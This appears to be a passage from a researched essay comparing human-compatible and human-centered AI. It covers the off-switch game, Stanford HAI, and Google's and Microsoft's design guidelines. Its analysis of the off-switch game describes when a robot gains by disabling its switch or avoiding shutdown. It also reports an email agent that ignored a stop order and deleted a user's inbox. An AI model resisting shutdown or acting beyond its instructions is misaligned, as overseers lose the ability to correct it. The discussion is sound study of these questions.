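Deferring to a perfect judge is best for the robot because the person allows the action only if it is good. If *U* is the value of the action and switching off is worth 0, deferring gives the robot the expected value of max(*U*, 0), which is at least as high as the expected value of either acting or switching off. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

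The argument requires the person's decision to carry information. A switch that cut the power at random half the time would reduce the value of the plan from 2 to 1, and the robot would do better to disable it. The game also differs from Horvitz's rule for when software should act or ask, because the robot's calculation includes the possibility of human correction.

But people make mistakes. If the person errs with probability *e*, deferring yields 6 − 10*e*. This beats acting only when *e* is below 0.4, which is also the probability that the robot's own best guess is wrong. When a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, deferring is better only if the person errs less often than the robot would. A robot that is 95 percent sure the action is good should therefore override anyone who errs more than 5 percent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accepted this, and gave the example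 of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where the toddler should not have an off switch.

So a great deal depends on the person's error rate, *e*. HCI researchers can measure it by having people review a system's proposals, then counting the good ones they reject and the bad ones they approve. The result depends on how much the screen shows, how long the list is and how rushed the reviewer is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley instead assumed a formula in which the probability that the person lets the action proceed is 1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where *U* is what the action is worth and a larger β means a less reliable person. With β at 5, the person decides wrongly about 12 percent of the time when the action is worth 10 or −10, and about 45 percent of the time when it is worth 1 or −1. The formula makes mistakes rarer when more is at stake, which is convenient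 for the theory but may not be true of someone who is panicking.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) called such assumptions "typically not realistic". It worked out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and showed that this choice depends on only five statistics. That is an improvement, but someone still has to find the values of those statistics for a given person and task.

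The game also assumes that the switch works unless the robot has disabled it. Summer Yue was right to order her agent to stop, but the order had no effect. An HCI researcher would count that as a failure of control even if the agent had no incentive to resist.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants increases its deference but makes it less useful, and that this loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They also noted that the person's use of the switch is the robot's only source of new information in the game. If the robot could learn what the person wants in another way, it might disable the switch, learn, and then decide for itself.

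*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a later version, drops the assumption that the person knows everything relevant. The person and the robot see different things, and the robot sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown even when the person is perfectly rational. This is because the person may be about to stop a good action without information that the robot has. An interface that showed the person this information could remove that reason to avoid shutdown, but the paper also found that limited communication can sometimes make the robot defer less.

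### "Human-compatible" and "human-centered"

Both terms promise machines that serve people, and they are easy to confuse. They differ mainly in what their advocates set out to design.

| | Human-compatible AI | Human-centered AI |
|---|---|---|
| What is designed | The machine's objective, and how it learns about preferences | The whole working arrangement, including the interface, the job and the training |
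| Who the human is | Anyone with preferences, from one user to all of humanity | Particular users, and others whom the system affects |
| What control means | The machine has reason to accept correction | People can see what it is doing, direct it, stop it and undo the result |
| Which failure is feared | A capable machine pursues the wrong objective and people cannot stop it | People lose understanding, skill or responsibility, or cannot recover from an error |

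Russell has never kept the terms strictly apart. The university that hosted his lecture with the airport example announced it as a "human-centered approach" to AI, though the video was titled *How Not to Destroy the World With AI*. In 2022, shortly before he was due to address a conference on intelligent user interfaces, he said in an interview for HIIT, *To benefit humans, the best AI is a ‘naive’ AI*, that he saw "a lot of overlap" between his work and HCI. He called human-centered AI an old notion to which his group was trying to give "a specific technical meaning", and pointed out that a menu is already a way for people to tell a computer their preferences.

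The technical meaning is narrower than the old one. Mike Cooley wanted the machinist to keep planning the cut at the lathe. An assistance game can account for this only if the machinist prefers to do the planning and the machinist's behavior reveals that preference. People often choose the easier tool without thinking about the skills they will have forgotten in ten years. Russell shares the worry. In *If We Succeed* he describes a future in which people grow feeble because machines run everything for them. He suspects that people would design machines to be slightly more helpful than is good for their users, but his principles include no way to prevent this.

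He also agrees that an accurate system is not enough. In the same essay he calls for "a theory of sociotechnical embedding", an account of how an AI system fits into the society around it, much as city planning does for buildings. He leaves that subject to other contributors and returns to the control of very capable machines. CHAI later divided its work in a similar way. In *Progress Report*, Russell (2023) describes two linked workshops from the previous year, one on provably safe AI and one on ethical design, which included human-centered design. The first group was meant to make it possible to build what the second group's design processes produced. HCI researchers who take Winograd's "design" approach see building as part of designing, so they would be uneasy with that order of work.

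Human-centered AI and alignment research differ less over who "the human" is than their critics suggest. A common complaint against Russell is that a small group will choose the machine's values. He replied to one such complaint in Noema magazine, and Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI* printed the reply alongside passages from Russell's 2019 book. Russell said he knew nobody in alignment who believed in installing a single universal set of values. He used "value" as economists do, to mean how much someone wants a thing, "from pizza to paradise", and preferred to speak of preferences. He said a machine could learn a separate model of each person's preferences, with billions of models if necessary.

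Russell's approach answers the charge that he wants to install his own morality, but it does not settle what a machine should do when people want incompatible things. Russell replied that somebody has to make such trade-offs, whether it is an AI system, the United Nations or God. That is true, but it leaves open who decides how the machine makes them. Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us* describes some of the difficulties. If a machine adds up everyone's happiness, people can gain by exaggerating their feelings, and it isn't clear whether the machine should count the pleasure some people take in others' suffering. It is also unclear whether anyone would buy a household robot that gave strangers' interests the same weight as its owner's.

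### The harder objections

Human-compatible AI has a more serious problem with its third principle, because behavior alone does not reveal preferences. Russell's example is a chess player who makes a losing move. A machine that assumed the player was perfectly rational would infer that they wanted to lose. But the player could equally have wanted to win and blundered. Observing more games won't necessarily help, since each new move can be explained either way. The machine needs some information about how people make mistakes before it can infer what they want.

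Russell answers that the machine must learn how people actually think, including their limited memory and their habit of breaking large goals into smaller ones. He treats this as a research problem, and assistance games can include imperfect people. This is a reasonable reply for chess, where researchers know a lot from psychology and computer analysis about what good and bad moves look like. It is less convincing for choosing a career, where the person may have no settled preferences. Russell admits that preferences change with experience, and that a machine could quietly shape people's wishes to make them easier to satisfy, which would make it appear to be serving them well.

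The problem with human-centered AI is that a stop button, a clear display and an undo command work only if the machine doesn't interfere with them. If a very capable system had a reason to get around them, better controls would be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that switching off such a system might be no easier than winning at Go against AlphaGo, the program that defeated the world's best players. Anyone who wants people to stay in control therefore needs to explain why the machine would let them.

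An advocate of human-centered AI can answer that designers don't have to give a machine that much power. They can keep the stop command outside the model, limit which files and accounts it can reach, and require a person's approval for anything irreversible. This is a good answer for an email agent, and it doesn't require solving the problem of human preferences first. For a system capable of looking for ways around those limits, it works only if the limits hold. The off-switch game gives such a system a reason to cooperate, but only if the person at the switch can tell a good action from a bad one, so that person still needs an interface that shows the difference.

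## Universities adopt the name "human-centered AI", 2018–2021

In March 2018, about a year and a half after Stuart Russell opened his center at Berkeley, Fei-Fei Li published an essay in The New York Times that gave a different account of how AI should serve people. Li, a Stanford computer science professor on leave at Google, had helped create ImageNet, a huge collection of labeled photographs that set off much of the boom in machine learning. Google reprinted the essay on its blog as *How to make AI that's good for people*. In it, Li called her approach "human-centered AI" and gave it three goals.

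First, AI should have more of the depth of human intelligence. A program in Li's lab had captioned a photograph as a man riding a horse but failed to identify both as bronze sculptures. She doubted that machines with such narrow perception could anticipate people's needs, and wanted programmers to get help from psychology and sociology. Second, AI should enhance people instead of replacing them. In an operating room, for instance, software could keep track of routine tasks and guard against fatigue while the surgeon did the work requiring dexterity. Third, concern for AI's effects on people should guide its development at every step.

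The second goal was Engelbart's, but the first is in tension with it, because a program that sees and reasons more as people do is a better substitute for them as well as a better assistant. Li conceded that no amount of ingenuity would fully remove the threat to jobs. Tony (2018) raised an objection on the day the essay appeared, in *Fei-Fei Li*, a post on a City University of New York blog. The post quoted Joseph Aoun, the president of Northeastern University, who had written that employers will replace workers whenever technology lets them, and that stopping them would mean changing the basic incentives of a market economy. Li had asked companies to temper their ambition with ethical policies, which would not change those incentives.

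### How Stanford's institute began

In Stanford HAI's *Opening the Gate* (2019), Li and John Etchemendy trace the idea to a conversation in her driveway in the summer of 2016, before she wrote the essay. Etchemendy, a philosopher and logician, was then Stanford's provost. Li told him that the people building AI nearly all came from mathematics, computer science and engineering, and that very few were women. She wanted the humanities and social sciences to influence the technology. At Google Cloud, where she worked from early 2017 to September 2018, she saw customers in every industry adopt AI. She and Etchemendy developed the plan with James Landay, an HCI researcher, and Chris Manning, who works on language and machine learning.

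In Stanford HAI's *HAI at Age 2* (2021), Jonathan Levin, then dean of the business school, recalls a series of dinners that helped shape the plan. Bob King, a philanthropist who was excited by AI but worried about its effect on the labor force, hosted them with a Stanford trustee. Faculty, executives and officials discussed what Stanford could set up. According to Levin, Li and Etchemendy settled on "human-centered" to convey that every aspect of humanity and society belonged at the center of the discussion. Shneiderman and Horvitz cared about how a person directs a piece of software, whereas Stanford's founders cared at least as much about which departments had a say in AI. To gauge interest, the university offered small grants, received nearly a hundred proposals and made awards in all seven of its schools.

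Li and Etchemendy announced the initiative on October 18, 2018, and the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) opened on March 18, 2019. Li spoke to more than 900 people at the opening, and the other speakers included Bill Gates, DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis and the governor of California. Stanford HAI's *Stanford’s New Institute Will Unite Humanities and Computer Science* (2019) reports that about 200 faculty members had already agreed to give the institute some of their time. In New America's *AI and the future of work, policy and geopolitics* (2019), an interview from that November, Anne-Marie Slaughter told Li that not many people had heard the name.

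The institute's three commitments are Li's three goals in a new order, so that their initials spell HAI:

- **Human impact:** researchers should study and forecast AI's effects on people, and developers should take those effects into account.
- **Augmentation:** AI should extend what people can do, not replace them.
- **Intelligence:** researchers should develop AI as subtle and nuanced as human intelligence.

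The Gradient's *Stanford's Human-Centered AI Launch Symposium* said that HAI, unlike many other AI efforts, did not aim to build AI that rivals people. That describes HAI's commitment to augmentation well but its commitment to intelligence rather poorly. At the launch, Justine Cassell of Carnegie Mellon complained that "augmentation" was a buzzword. She thought it suited a tool, but that people also collaborate with AI systems and even compete with them. Russ Altman of Stanford replied that "collaboration" suggests equality, which is wrong for a system that is supposed to put human welfare first.

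### Grants, Congress and the AI Index

HAI mostly pays for other people's research. Before it opened, it had funded about 50 projects on subjects such as placing refugees, detecting bias in algorithms and the effect of AI on doctors' decisions. It had spent more than $40 million on research by March 2024, according to Stanford HAI (2024). In 2021 it began testing an ethics and society review for its grants.

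HAI's policy work is mostly teaching, including a three-day boot camp where congressional aides learn how AI works and what risks it poses. The institute also lobbied for a national research resource, through which the government would supply academics with data and computing power. Li and Etchemendy saw that only large companies could afford the amounts that the newest AI required. HAI proposed the resource in 2019, and the National Science Foundation started a pilot in 2024.

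HAI's best-known product is the AI Index, a yearly report of figures on research, technical performance, investment, regulation and public opinion. It first appeared in 2017, before the institute existed. HAI's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which opened in 2021, studies large models that developers adapt to many tasks. It has tested more than 30 of them and graded their makers on transparency. Alignment researchers also test models, so they would probably find the center's daily work more familiar than the rest of HAI's.

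### The dangers its founders named

Stanford HAI's *Introducing Stanford's Human-Centered AI Initiative* (October 2018) lists three worries: automation that threatens millions of jobs, AI-generated content that makes it hard to tell fact from fiction, and machine learning that amplifies prejudice. By the launch, Li and Etchemendy had added privacy violations and companies releasing products without proper safety tests. According to Axios' *AI's uneasy coming of age* (2019), Etchemendy told reporters that the people who built the internet had been naive about the harm it could do, and that people needed to be "100 times more vigilant" with AI. Even so, the worst case Levin described two years later was persistent unemployment.

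None of these texts discusses an AI system that its operators cannot stop. The October announcement does say "We can't control something so diffuse", but Li and Etchemendy were comparing AI with nuclear energy and biotechnology, and meant that no single authority could govern the spread of a technology anyone could develop cheaply. Russell was concerned with whether a particular machine would accept correction from the person operating it. The launch coverage comes closest to his concern in a remark by Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist, that the quest for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) raises profound ethical and political questions, though he isn't quoted on what they are.

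The founders knew about the debate over AI alignment. The program for the opening day, Stanford HAI's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Symposium*, lists Russell, Horvitz and Winograd among the institute's distinguished fellows. It also lists a Stanford Center for AI Safety, which is separate from the later nonprofit of that name. *Fei-Fei Li's Quest to Make AI Better for Humanity*, a WIRED profile (Hempel, 2018), describes Li as thinking that warnings about a threat to human existence received too much attention, a view she still held years later. She also used the vocabulary of alignment. *Researchers Call for More Humanity in Artificial Intelligence*, WIRED's report on one of the institute's conferences, describes her asking how to make software "aligned with human values", but the article pairs this with removing bias.

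Her priorities were reasonable for someone who worked with the AI of 2018. Russell was thinking about machines that nobody had built yet, while biased software was already doing harm. A program that mistook a statue for a rider was not close to outwitting people. At the launch, Kate Crawford described police forecasting systems that had learned from records of unlawful policing. She also asked who the "we" responsible for AI was supposed to be, and doubted that the private sector could regulate itself.

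The two sets of worries can be connected. *Assessing Artificial Intelligence for Humanity* separates "dark" scenarios, in which AI attacks people, from "grey" ones, in which there is no attack but people hand over one task and decision after another because the machines are efficient, until they have little control left. On this view, replacement at work is the first stage of losing control, and an institute committed to augmentation would have a strong reason to study it. Stanford's founding texts treat replacement only as a matter of jobs and dignity.

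### Wei Xu claims the subject for HCI

In the summer of 2019, Wei Xu, a psychologist working on HCI at Intel, wrote in an ACM magazine that his colleagues were about to miss their chance. *Toward Human-Centered AI* (Xu, 2019) listed Stanford, Berkeley and MIT as universities that had founded institutes for human-centered AI, although Berkeley's center called its subject "human-compatible" AI. Xu thought their agenda covered ethics and technology but neglected a third component, which he called human factors design: making AI that people can understand, that meets a need, and that is easy to use.

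Xu thought AI was where personal computers had been in the 1980s, before HCI specialists introduced user-centered methods. He cited a usability test in which the three leading voice assistants failed at every main type of complex task. He also blamed interface design for some of the deaths from self-driving cars, because the interface has to let a person take over quickly in an emergency.

Xu's most useful distinction was between explainable AI and comprehensible AI. DARPA was then paying 13 universities and research institutes to develop machine-learning systems that could explain their outputs. Xu pointed out that an explanation that satisfies a data scientist may mean nothing to a patient who has just learned that a program rated cancer as likely. Whether an explanation works depends on the reader, so researchers have to test it on the people who will use it. He found that most earlier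 work, led by AI specialists, had not included such tests.

Xu's complaint about Stanford is accurate about the October 2018 announcement he relied on, which mentions fields from genomics to law but never HCI. It is too harsh about the people involved, since an HCI researcher had helped found the institute and several were on stage at the launch, where a third of the program dealt with augmentation.

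Xu mentions loss of control in only one sentence of his article, noting that some people fear AI will eventually reject human beings. He said more about it after joining the Center for Psychological Sciences at Zhejiang University in China, which became an early Asian base for this approach. In *From Human-Computer Interaction to Human-AI Interaction*, Xu, Dainoff and colleagues (2021) acknowledge the warnings of Russell, Stephen Hawking and others about general AI. They insist that people must remain the ultimate decision makers and argue that nobody can guarantee this without good interaction design. They also expect advanced systems to set or adjust their own goals, but they don't discuss why such a system would let a person make the final decision, which is the question behind the off-switch game.

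### One name for many things

Researchers in Europe also took up the name before they agreed on what it meant. Serafini, Barbosa and colleagues (2021), a group led from the research institute Fondazione Bruno Kessler in Trento, Italy, complained in *On some foundational aspects of human centered Artificial Intelligence* that the term had no clear definition. They proposed the term "HCAI agent" for any robot or program with AI components that interacts or collaborates with people. This definition is clear but sets no standard, so it would include the agent that emptied Summer Yue's inbox.

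Others did set standards, but these differed. Riedl (2019) argues in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* that a human-centered system should understand people's social and cultural world and help them understand the system. Landay holds that designers have to consider the user, the community and society at the same time. In Stanford HAI's *How do we design and develop human centered AI*, he gives the example of a self-driving car, which might suit its passenger perfectly and still make traffic worse because people would put up with longer commutes. An HCI study of the passenger would not reveal this problem, or that a city might do better to spend the money on public transportation.

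*From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence* (2023) cites a review by Capel and Brereton that sorted research described as human-centered AI into four clusters: explaining AI, designing and evaluating it, human teamwork with AI, and ethics. None of the four headings refers to alignment or catastrophic risk. *What is Human-Centeredness in Human-Centered AI?* (2025) collected 81 definitions and extracted 26 attributes from them. Two of these attributes, "human-centric design" and "human-centered design principles", nearly repeat the term being defined.

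A loose name helps a university that wants lawyers, doctors and engineers in one institute, and Stanford benefited from it. But it also makes it hard to say what would count as failure. Cooley could have told a manufacturer that its lathe was not human-centered because the machinist no longer planned the cut. Few of these definitions would let anyone reject a product so firmly.

### The institute in 2026

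In May 2026 Stanford merged HAI with its data science program and kept the HAI name. Landay directs the combined institute, and Li advises the university's president on AI. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Merges AI and Data Science Efforts Under Single Institute* (2026) reports a network of more than 400 scholars and $60 million in grants to date. The institute now also runs Marlowe, the university's computing cluster for AI research. Stanford HAI's *About* still states the same three commitments. It groups the work under scientific discovery, education and AI's effects on society, and says the institute will publish models, data and software openly.

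In January, HAI formed an alliance with the Swiss National AI Institute, a joint venture of the technical universities in Zurich and Lausanne, to develop what Stanford HAI (2026) calls open, human-centered AI. HAI is also talking with universities in Asia and the Middle East, because Landay does not want to export "a Silicon Valley worldview" (Stanford HAI, *Why Stanford Is Restructuring For AI's Next Era*, 2026). A recent Stanford HAI press release lists AI safety among the fields of HAI's senior fellows. Seven years after the launch, Landay is still working out what "human-centered AI" should require of researchers in practice.

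## Design guidelines from Google and Microsoft, 2017–2026

Companies needed practical guidance sooner than Stanford did, because their designers were already putting machine learning into email, maps and photo albums. Google set up its People + AI Research group, PAIR, in July 2017, eight months before Fei-Fei Li's essay appeared. Its founders, Wattenberg and Viégas (2017), wrote in *PAIR* that the group would work for engineers, for professionals such as doctors and farmers, and for everyday users. They suggested treating AI as a material to design with. 9to5Google counted 12 full-time staff at the launch. The group first released two tools that let engineers examine a model's training data, since faults in a machine-learning system can come from the data as well as the code.

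### Google's Guidebook

PAIR's main product for designers came out on May 8, 2019. Google PAIR's *People + AI Guidebook* (2019) draws on more than a hundred people from Google's product teams, other companies and universities. Its six chapters follow the order in which a team develops a product:

1. **User Needs + Defining Success:** whether AI suits the problem, and what the system should count as success.
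2. **Data Collection + Evaluation:** which data the product needs and where to get them.
3. **Mental Models:** what users will expect of the system, including how it will change.
4. **Explainability + Trust:** how to explain the system, and whether to show how confident it is.
5. **Feedback + Control:** how users can correct and direct it.
6. **Errors + Graceful Failure:** how to diagnose an error and tell the user what to do next.

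Each chapter of Google PAIR's guidebook has a worksheet, mostly intended for a team to fill in together and argue over. In the *Guidebook Workshop Facilitator Guide*, teams write the good and bad headlines that their use of data might produce. In *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines* (Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2023), a designer working on medical diagnosis described asking each colleague to write down separately who the product was for, what it would do and why that was worth having. The answers differed, so the team could settle those differences before building anything.

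The first chapter's advice is to make sure that the system solves a problem people actually have. A product manager in the same study described a search team that skipped this step. Its data scientists worked on predicting when the last relevant result would finish loading, so that the search could stop. When the team finally studied its users, it found that they looked at the first three results and didn't care whether the rest were still loading.

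An alignment researcher would recognize this as a badly chosen objective, a small example of the King Midas problem. The first chapter tells teams to "design your reward function", using a common term from alignment research. Google tells teams to ask users and pick a better target before building, whereas Stuart Russell wants the machine to remain uncertain about its target. Asking users first takes less work, and it's enough when a mistake would only lead to a wasted feature.

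The choice of objective also determines which errors a product makes. The Guidebook explains this through precision (the share of flagged items that are flagged correctly) and recall (the share of items needing a flag that get one). Suppose 100 of a user's 1,000 emails need an answer. On a loose setting, the program flags 180 emails and catches 90 of the 100, for a precision of 50 percent and a recall of 90 percent. On a strict setting, it flags 75 emails, 70 of them correctly, so precision rises to 93 percent and recall falls to 70 percent. If a flag is just a colored dot, the loose setting is better, because a needless dot does little harm. If the program automatically answers every flagged email, the loose setting sends 90 unwanted replies and the strict one sends five.

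### How Microsoft arrived at 18 guidelines

Microsoft researchers presented their own guidance at the CHI conference the same week. *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines* (2020), which also covers Apple, found that Microsoft had the fewest guidelines and was the only one of the three companies to explain how it had developed and tested them.

In *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019) started with 168 recommendations from industry guidance, public articles and research papers. Three of the researchers grouped these into 35 ideas. The team cut the list to 20 by dropping ideas that were too vague ("build trust"), fitted only one kind of product, or applied equally to software without AI. Eleven members then spent an hour looking for these 20 in 13 products and features they had chosen. The team merged guidelines that overlapped,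 split those that gave several instructions at once, and removed some that they could rarely observe. The final 18 guidelines are grouped into four phases of use.

| Phase | What the system should do |
|---|---|
| Initially | (1) Show what it can do; (2) show how often it may be wrong |
| During interaction | (3) Pick a suitable moment to act or interrupt; (4) show what matters to the current task; (5) respect social norms; (6) avoid reinforcing biases |
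| When wrong | (7) Be easy to call up; (8) be easy to dismiss; (9) be easy to correct; (10) ask, or do less, when unsure what the user wants; (11) explain why it acted |
| Over time | (12) Remember recent exchanges; (13) learn from the user's behavior; (14) change cautiously; (15) invite feedback on particular results; (16) show how the user's actions will affect it; (17) offer overall settings; (18) announce changes |

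Eight of the 18 guidelines match principles in Horvitz's 1999 paper, and Horvitz was on the team. But the team left out his central principle, that a system should weigh the costs and benefits of acting while it is uncertain, and his advice to be especially conservative at first. It omitted both because developers have to build such behavior into the model, where an evaluator looking at the screen can't easily check it. This was sensible for a checklist that designers could use on any product, but it restricted the guidelines to the interface, while alignment researchers worked almost entirely on the model. Amershi and colleagues hoped that later work would show how designers and model developers could apply such principles together.

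They then tested the guidelines with 49 practitioners who had at least a year's experience in HCI, most recruited inside one large software company. The practitioners examined 20 popular products, two in each of ten categories such as navigation, email and voice assistants. Each took one feature of a product they knew and looked for cases where it followed or broke each guideline. After removing duplicates and misunderstandings, the team had 785 examples. The product followed the guideline in 313 of them and broke it in 277, and 89 were neutral. In the other 106, the practitioner judged that the guideline did not apply.

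Products did well at showing relevant information and remembering recent exchanges, but badly at showing how often they made mistakes, offering overall settings and, despite years of research on explanation, making the reasons for their behavior clear. A person testing a shopping site had "no idea why this is being shown to me". Bias was harder to spot. One practitioner thought a navigation app couldn't be biased, but another noticed that a similar app didn't let users set a slower walking pace, as if everyone who walked were healthy.

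The team reworded nine guidelines in response to the practitioners' confusion. Eleven experts then compared the old and new versions and preferred the new wording for eight of them. This is good evidence that designers can understand the guidelines and find examples of them in many kinds of products. But a guideline such as "make it easy to correct mistakes" was very unlikely to fail such a test, and the study did not measure whether users were better off.

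### Applying them to an email assistant

For example, a colleague might write to ask whether a user can still meet on Thursday at three or would rather move the meeting to next week. An assistant that drafts replies can't know which the user prefers, so under guideline 10 it offers two short drafts instead of choosing. Under guideline 11, it adds a note below the first draft that the calendar shows Thursday at three as free. If the user has a dentist appointment then but never entered it in the calendar, they can see from the note why the draft is wrong.

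Under Guideline 9, the user can change the wording before sending. If the user always deletes the opening "I hope you're well", the assistant could learn to leave it out. Guideline 16 then requires the assistant to say that future drafts will omit the phrase, so that a user who only wanted to be curt with one person can object.

The guidelines conflict slightly. Two drafts and a note take longer to read than one draft, and an assistant that announces everything it has learned soon becomes a nuisance. Amershi and colleagues expected such conflicts and left designers to resolve them. All four guidelines work because the assistant stops at a draft, whereas if it sent the reply itself, the user would find out about the dentist from the colleague.

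### Do designers use them?

Yildirim and colleagues interviewed 31 designers, researchers and product managers from 23 teams at 14 organizations, 16 of them at Google. All had already used the Guidebook, so the study can't show how widely it is used. Google funded the work, its lawyers reviewed the manuscript, and two of the researchers had helped create similar industry guidelines.

Teams consulted Google's guidelines on design problems, but they also taught courses from them and cited them to win arguments. One product manager said that without principles to point to, a design decision comes down to everyone's personal preference. Eleven of the 23 teams had written their own guidelines, often using Google's as a model, because they wanted examples from their own field. One designer found "medical" too broad and needed examples from medical imaging.

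People relied most on the Guidebook's chapter about explanation and trust and least on the one about data. Most worked with models that someone else had already trained. Of the 20 who weren't managers, only three had helped collect the initial training data. Several wanted help choosing what to build, and one said that projects arrived "pre-baked with machine learning", which left little chance to ask whether they needed it. The designers thought the Guidebook had improved their products but had trouble measuring by how much.

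These interviews help explain the distance from alignment research. A designer who joins a project after training can change a button's label, when the system interrupts users or how they undo its actions, but has little influence over the goals the model learned.

### Do users benefit?

The largest test of Microsoft's 18 guidelines used written scenarios. For *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys* (2023), Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues ran a separate online experiment on each guideline. Every participant read about two fictional office programs that differed only in whether they followed the guideline. Some participants read that both programs worked well most of the time, and others that both worked well only sometimes. Three of the study's four authors worked at Microsoft.

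Two of the experiments failed because participants didn't see the intended difference. In the other 16, the researchers analyzed answers from 1,043 people, of whom 904, or 87 percent, preferred the program that followed the guideline. The results for single guidelines are more useful than the total:

| Guideline | What the better program did | Preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| 4, relevant information | Defined acronyms as the user's workplace does | 40 of 66 |
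| 3, timing | Held back notifications while the user was busy | 55 of 68 |
| 9, correction | Let the user adjust a suggested slide layout | 56 of 60 |
| 11, explanation | Made an explanation of its suggestions available | 64 of 65 |

Being able to adjust the layout had a large effect on how much in control people felt, accounting for about a third of the variation in their ratings (a generalized eta squared of 0.32). Holding back notifications also made people feel more in control on average, but five of those who preferred the program that didn't hold them back gave control as their reason. Some who rejected the tailored acronyms wanted to see every definition, and a few disliked the idea of software reading their files.

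Participants' trust rose when they were told that an explanation was available, even though they never saw one. A company could therefore follow guideline 11 with a useless explanation and still gain its users' trust. Li and colleagues warned designers about this danger.

One of the failed experiments tested guideline 2. One program offered "designs you might like" and the other "designs you will like". Of 60 people, 22 could not tell the programs apart, and another 20 noticed the wording but did not connect it with how well the program worked. Amershi and colleagues had given a similar phrase from a music service, "we think you'll like", as an example of the guideline in use, but most users probably ignore a hedge like that.

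Reading a scenario is also a poor substitute for using a product. Whether the program was described as working well made little difference to most results, and Li and colleagues suspected that one sentence about mistakes can't convey how frustrating they are. This is a serious gap, because five of the guidelines apply when the system is wrong. The 87 percent figure is good evidence of what people say they want when they compare two descriptions, but weaker evidence of what helps them at work.

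Averages can also hide differences between users. In *Human-AI Interaction for Diverse Humans*, Anderson, Li and colleagues (2021) went back to 1,016 of the participants and grouped them by how they approach technology, such as whether they avoid risks or learn by tinkering. They found 112 patterns that the averages had hidden, and these styles helped explain differences between men and women. Testing an assistant only on confident users who learn by tinkering may therefore reveal little about how other people use it.

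### What agents change

Microsoft's study covered narrow features, such as suggesting a photo album or completing a word. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction*, argue that the 2019 guidelines and Horvitz's principles mainly suit such bounded tasks. Three assumptions behind the guidelines need checking: that the product has a limited set of functions, that the user can see its errors, and that the user can correct them.

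The first guideline fails for a general agent because a designer can list what an album feature does, but not everything an agent can do by writing code, using a browser and calling on other programs. Users can more easily understand limits on which accounts and files the agent can reach.

Errors were not always visible even in 2019. Nobody in Microsoft's study found an example of guideline 10 in the social networks, and one practitioner said it was hard to assess without long use and some knowledge of the system's inner workings. Errors are much harder to see with agents, because a mistake at the third step may show only in the result of the thirtieth. Summer Yue saw the deletions but not the loss of her instruction. Guideline 10 would not have caught the problem, since it relies on the system detecting its own uncertainty, and an agent without the instruction would have no cause to detect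 any. Guideline 12, on remembering recent exchanges, matters more. Its example in 2019 was a search engine that correctly identified whom "he" referred to in a follow-up question, but for an agent the same ability can determine whether it follows a restriction.

Users can still correct an agent that works on drafts or keeps earlier versions of files, but they can't take back an email or a payment it has sent. Guideline 8 covers dismissing an unwanted service, which in Microsoft's examples meant scrolling past a shopping recommendation. Dismissing an agent means stopping it partway through a job, perhaps with half the files moved. The guidelines also assume that the system won't work around its controls.

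Zhu and colleagues propose 14 principles for agents, based on 106 research papers. Several extend Microsoft's guidelines, and the principles are grouped into nearly the same four phases. The newer ideas include letting control pass between the user and the agent as the risk changes, storing the user's goals as well as past actions, and preventing unhealthy dependence. Zhu and colleagues suggest testing shared control by checking whether a user can inspect, interrupt, override or redirect what the agent is doing.

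They also rated nine products on a scale from −2 to +2. ChatGPT scored highest, at 1.14, and the companion app Character.ai lowest, at −0.36. Preventing dependence had the lowest average of any principle, at −1.22. Each rating comes from a single evaluator, so small differences between products mean little.

Many of the 106 papers studied simpler, scripted agents. Zhu and colleagues reply that their principles describe the relationship between a person and an agent, which outlasts any particular technology. That is plausible for advice such as setting accurate expectations, but less so for recovering from errors. The principle of sharing the work of repair rests mainly on one study of chatbots that misunderstood people's phrasing. Users in that study liked it best when both sides adapted, but rewording a request together is a very different task from recovering 200 deleted emails.

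### How the companies revised their guidance

Google has changed its guidance more visibly. The second edition of Google PAIR's *People + AI Guidebook* added design patterns, case studies and a workshop kit. Google's *Building Trusted AI Products with the PAIR Guidebook* describes the guidebook's emphasis on data practices and on users trusting a product only as much as it deserves. By August 2025 PAIR had a newer set of principles. The first, according to Design Principles FTW's *Principles for AI design by PAIR* (2025), is to design for the right level of user autonomy, which involves knowing when people are willing to delegate a task and when to leave them in full control. Shneiderman and Maes debated the same question in 1997.

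The other principles in Principles.design's *PAIR AI Design Principles* include aligning datasets and models with how people actually use AI systems, and continuing safety work as the technology changes. The wording now resembles that of alignment research. "Aligning" here means preparing a model for unexpected tasks and settings, which is close to addressing the problem Amodei and colleagues called distributional shift, but the principle doesn't cover systems that pursue the wrong goal.

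In September 2026, Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* still presented the original 18 guidelines, along with a workbook for choosing among them and a library of examples. Microsoft covers agents in a separate design guide, *Responsible AI*, on the grounds that they act with more autonomy and need extra care. The guide requires designers to always tell users when an agent is active and how autonomous it is. A product that scores 0 or 1 on setting expectations for agents fails the company's review regardless of its other scores.

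That rule is stricter than any of the 18 guidelines, which a team could weigh against one another. It would have helped Yue only if the software had also alerted her when her instruction was lost.

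## "Human-centric" AI in government documents, 2019–2021

In the first half of 2019, governments began to publish principles for everyone who builds or uses AI, whereas Google and Microsoft had written their guidance for product teams. Many governments called their approach "human-centric" or "human-centred". Officials used these terms in four senses: AI should respect human rights, people should oversee it, it should increase their wellbeing, and they should share its economic benefits. A system can meet one of these demands and fail another. For example, an official might check every welfare refusal that an AI system recommends, which satisfies the demand for oversight, but still apply rules that discriminate against disabled claimants.

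### Japan's Social Principles

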